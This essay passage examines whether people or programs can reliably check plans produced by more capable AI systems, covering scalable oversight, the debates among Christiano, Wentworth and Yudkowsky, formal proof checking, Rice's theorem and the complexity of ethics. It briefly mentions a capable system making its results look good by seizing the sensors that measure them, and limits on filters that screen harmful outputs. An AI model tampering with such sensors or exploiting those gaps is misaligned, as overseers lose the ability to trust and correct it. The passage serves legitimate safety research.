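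Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, proposes supervising AI in a series of levels. People train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate alone, such as confirming a reported bug. They then use it to help evaluate harder tasks, such as writing a whole program, and train a better assistant on those. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people who read a language model's criticisms of a summary found 50% more flaws than people without this help. It is hard to know where to stop, because at some level people can no longer tell whether to trust the assistant.

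Confirming that no flaws remain is also harder than confirming a flaw that has been found. As with the judges of household plans, repairs end when the assistant has no more objections, even if flaws remain. To measure what reviewers miss, Leike suggests planting flaws in good answers and counting how many they find with and without help. This estimates how often reviewers miss flaws like the planted ones, but not how often they miss kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

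Christiano asked for an example of a software flaw that stays hard to confirm even after someone has reported it. Wentworth answered that a lack of known examples is weak evidence, because people would rarely recognise such a flaw as a flaw. Christiano thought the question could be tested anyway. He looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Researchers can also look for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and for cases where the truth eventually comes out by other means.

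For example, in 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when one of them found a mistake. The mistake was then easy to confirm, as Christiano would expect, but nobody had reported it for eleven years, even though Kempe had not been trying to fool anyone.

### The properties that matter most

Wentworth also argues that the properties people can easily check are often not the ones they most need to know about. People can easily tell that a chair holds their weight, but it is much harder to notice that the chair, desk and screen together put their neck at a slight angle, which causes pain hours later. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers can't see, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he claims that most of the goods in his house are worse than they could be in ways he did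 not notice when he bought them.

A commenter objected that Wentworth had changed the claim. Christiano's side holds that checking is easier than making, and a buyer who overlooks a fault in a refrigerator would find it even harder to build a better one. This is a fair reply if the question is whether to buy refrigerators or make them. But a plan filter must catch harmful plans often enough to be safe, and it can fail to do that even if checking a plan is easier than writing one.

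In the discussion of that post, Wentworth imagined an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was the best one for his long-term values. He could check every step of the logic, but he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were right, because he does not understand his values well enough. The argument is about judging consequences, so faster computers or better proofs would not answer it.

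He also argued that, among all possible research proposals, those that look good and are good are far rarer than those that merely look good, because they must meet an extra, complicated condition. Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a random promising proposal is almost certainly wrong. Christiano objected that this would apply equally to proposals written by people, and that it leaves out the evaluator's skill. Neither people nor machines write proposals by picking at random from everything that looks good.

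Wentworth answered that people can often trust the process behind a human proposal as well as the text. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this distinction in a 2025 essay on automating safety research. A reader who cannot check a string theory textbook line by line may still trust it because professors wrote it and were trying to get it right. Such evidence about motives is harder to get for an AI system, so its output needs closer inspection. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and least optimistic about conceptual work, which people can check only by thinking about it. Judging whether a plan's consequences are good is often conceptual work.

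### Can people foresee what a superhuman plan would do?

Yudkowsky, whose objections to displaying plans for human judgement date from 2012, made a stronger claim in 2022. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system more capable than people will consider options that they would not think of, and will use facts about the world that they don't know.
2. The effects of its plans depend on those facts.
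3. People therefore cannot work out the effects by reading the plan.
4. If they could foresee everything a plan would do, its author would not be more capable than they are in that field.

He compares such a plan to the design of an air conditioner sent to the thirteenth century. Its readers could build the machine from the drawings and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws unknown to them. He concludes that if a plan is powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI, people cannot check it before carrying it out.

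The argument applies to predicting consequences, but not to checking whether a plan follows rules. Readers in the thirteenth century could confirm that the drawings contain no blades. They could also reject the design because they did not understand it, the option Christiano stresses. He considers Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because people often successfully evaluate research they could not have done themselves.

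Rejecting whatever people can't follow protects them from surprises, but Christiano himself says it will rule out more and more good plans as AI systems learn things that their overseers don't know. Overseers who approve only plans they understand will then fall behind competitors who judge AI systems by results. Judging by results is also dangerous, because a sufficiently capable system could make its results look good by seizing control of the sensors that measure them. When he wrote, Christiano thought that neither problem was serious yet but that either could become so.

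Yudkowsky's premises are plausible for plans that depend on unknown science or on predicting many people's reactions, but much less plausible for a plan to cancel a flight. Even for ambitious plans, step 4 sets a higher standard than a reviewer needs. A reviewer can reject a plan after finding one bad consequence, and can accept one with enough confidence that nothing terrible will follow. People can sometimes get that confidence without foreseeing every detail, for example if each step is small and reversible. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when a single irreversible step matters most, because reviewers can't then rely on the steps being small and reversible.

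### What the proofs of 2026 show

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is extremely hard. A complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years said that the proof contains a completely new construction. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic.

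Human experts had failed to find this proof, but an ordinary computer can confirm it. The same was true of several other famous problems that AI systems solved that autumn. A system can therefore far exceed people in a field and still produce work that they can rely on without having to trust the system or follow its reasoning. This is the best evidence yet that checking is easier, at least when it means testing something against a stated rule.

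Lean confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. People still have to check that this statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. This is manageable because mathematicians agreed on the definitions long before the proof existed, but there is no agreed definition of respecting a patient's independence. Checking a proof also doesn't require predicting physical events, such as whether a bolt will jam.

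AI systems are weaker on tasks that have no such check. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives two examples from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Scoring arguments is a form of checking, so getting better at mathematics does not automatically make a model good at judging.

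According to Wei's "verifier's law", AI systems are easiest to train on tasks with objective answers that a program can check quickly, reliably and in large numbers, preferably with a score that ranks the attempts. Developers can sometimes create these conditions by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. A plan filter's specification and simulator serve the same purpose for plans. If Wei is right, generators will improve faster at satisfying the specification than at respecting the values and constraints it leaves out.

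Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, disputes the pessimistic reading. Models can be worse at a task and still improve at it quickly, and Todd finds rapid progress almost everywhere, with models only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. Verifiability is also a matter of degree, and skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over to others. METR's results are compatible with this because they compare models with people at a single point in time. If Todd is right, models may soon predict and judge consequences better than people do. To know whether models can be trusted to do this, we would still need some way to check their judgements, at least on a sample of cases where people are confident of the answer.

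### Rice's theorem

Testing a plan against a stated rule is the easiest of the three tasks, but no checker can handle every case. *Rice's theorem*, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, extends Turing's result about halting to all non-trivial properties of a program's behaviour, meaning those that some programs have and others don't. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property.

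The reason is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a checker could decide, for any plan written as a program, whether a care robot that follows it ever gives an overdose. Take any calculation P that has no effect outside the robot's computer, and write this plan:

1. Run P.
2. When P has finished, give an overdose.

The robot gives an overdose if P halts, and does no harm if P runs for ever. The checker's verdict on the plan would therefore show whether P halts. Since P could be any calculation, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

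The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every possible plan, but a checker could still be right about every plan that people actually write. The theorem also applies only if plans can contain loops without a fixed limit and use unlimited memory. A real computer has limited memory, so in theory a checker could examine all its states. But a plan that uses one kilobyte of memory can have up to 2⁸¹⁹² states, far too many to search.

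### Two ways around the theorem, and what they cost

Designers can make plans easier to check by restricting the language the generator writes them in. If every plan is a fixed sequence of actions, or has loops with a stated maximum number of repeats, the robot always finishes and a checker can in principle examine every case. *Soteria* rejects any plan with a loop. Many websites similarly have users write comments in a simple markup language, because unrestricted web code is hard to check for hidden attacks.

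Restricting the language rules out some good plans, such as "Turn the key until the bolt catches." The loss can be small. If the bolt catches four times out of five, a plan that allows five attempts fails only about once in 3,000 times, and the plan can include calling a nurse when that happens. The restriction is a bigger problem for a software agent that has to work through an unknown number of files or wait for replies that may never come.

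The other method keeps the richer language but lets the checker give up. After a time limit, it has proved that the plan obeys the rule, found a violation, or reached no conclusion. Suppose it examines 1,000 plans with these results:

| | Proved to obey the rule | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 good plans | 780 | 0 | 120 |
| 100 bad plans | 0 | 85 | 15 |

If the filter accepts undecided plans, 15 bad ones get through. If it rejects them, which is Christiano's policy of sending back whatever he cannot verify, the checker is sound but not complete. No bad plan gets through, but the filter also turns away 120 good plans, or 13% of the good ones.

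A longer time limit leaves fewer plans undecided, but no limit is long enough to decide every possible plan. Suppose that, for every good plan, the checker could eventually prove the plan is good. It could then search for a proof while simulating the plan. If the plan were good, the search would eventually find a proof, and if the plan gave an overdose, the simulation would eventually reach it. The checker would therefore always reach a correct verdict, which contradicts the theorem.

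Christiano mentions a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. A plan could run this search and give an overdose if it finds one. Mathematicians are confident that no contradiction exists, so the plan is harmless, but a checker that reasons only from those axioms can never prove that it is. No sensible generator would write such a plan, and rejecting it does no harm.

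For ordinary plans, the number of false rejections depends largely on whether the generator or the checker has to find the proof. A filter can require the generator to submit a proof with the plan, so the checker only has to confirm each step, as Lean does. Generators that can prove famous conjectures should be able to supply proofs for many plans that an automated checker would leave undecided. Requiring a proof doesn't help with writing the rule, though. Wentworth observes that stating formally what a program should do often takes at least as much work as writing the program.

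Checkers are also limited by how much they can compute in a reasonable time. Ball and colleagues proved in 2025, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones.

### How hard is it to compute what is right?

Similar limits apply to predicting and judging consequences with a moral theory that has been put into a form a program can use. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines problems from deontology, consequentialism (outcome-based theories such as utilitarianism), and virtue ethics, which stresses character and learning. Most of these problems are intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows too fast as they get larger, and some are undecidable, like the halting problem.

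Stenseke illustrates the problem with a salad bar. If each ingredient had a fixed taste value, a customer could make the best salad by taking everything with a positive value. But ingredients interact. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, for example, can each be delicious alone but horrible together. With 30 ingredients, finding the best salad by imagining one combination per second would take about 34 years.

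Plans have the same structure when their steps interact. Two medicines may each be safe alone but dangerous together. The salad bar also shows that the difficulty of a check depends on how it is worded. Tasting one salad is enough to confirm that it scores at least 7 out of 10, but confirming that it is the best possible salad may require comparing it with all the others. This is why checking a plan under utilitarianism, as Lindner and colleagues define it, is as hard as planning.

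Besides interacting steps, Stenseke also finds intractable or undecidable problems in working out causes from uncertain evidence, acting when part of the situation is hidden, anticipating other agents' choices, applying general rules, and learning from examples. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

These results concern perfect checking in the worst cases of problems that can grow without limit. A checker may handle the small problems in a household easily. A system can also settle for a plan that is good enough. Stenseke describes this as a trade-off between the ideal and the feasible, which is sharpest when time is short, as for a self-driving ambulance. For a plan filter, someone has to set a threshold for how much avoidable harm an acceptable plan may do.

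Human reviewers aren't perfect either. A nurse who approves the robot's plan hasn't compared it with every alternative, and Stenseke argues that limits on computation should inform what moral theories can reasonably expect of people. The impossibility of a perfect checker is therefore no reason to prefer a person to a program. The better choice is whichever makes fewer and less serious mistakes on the plans it has to check in practice.
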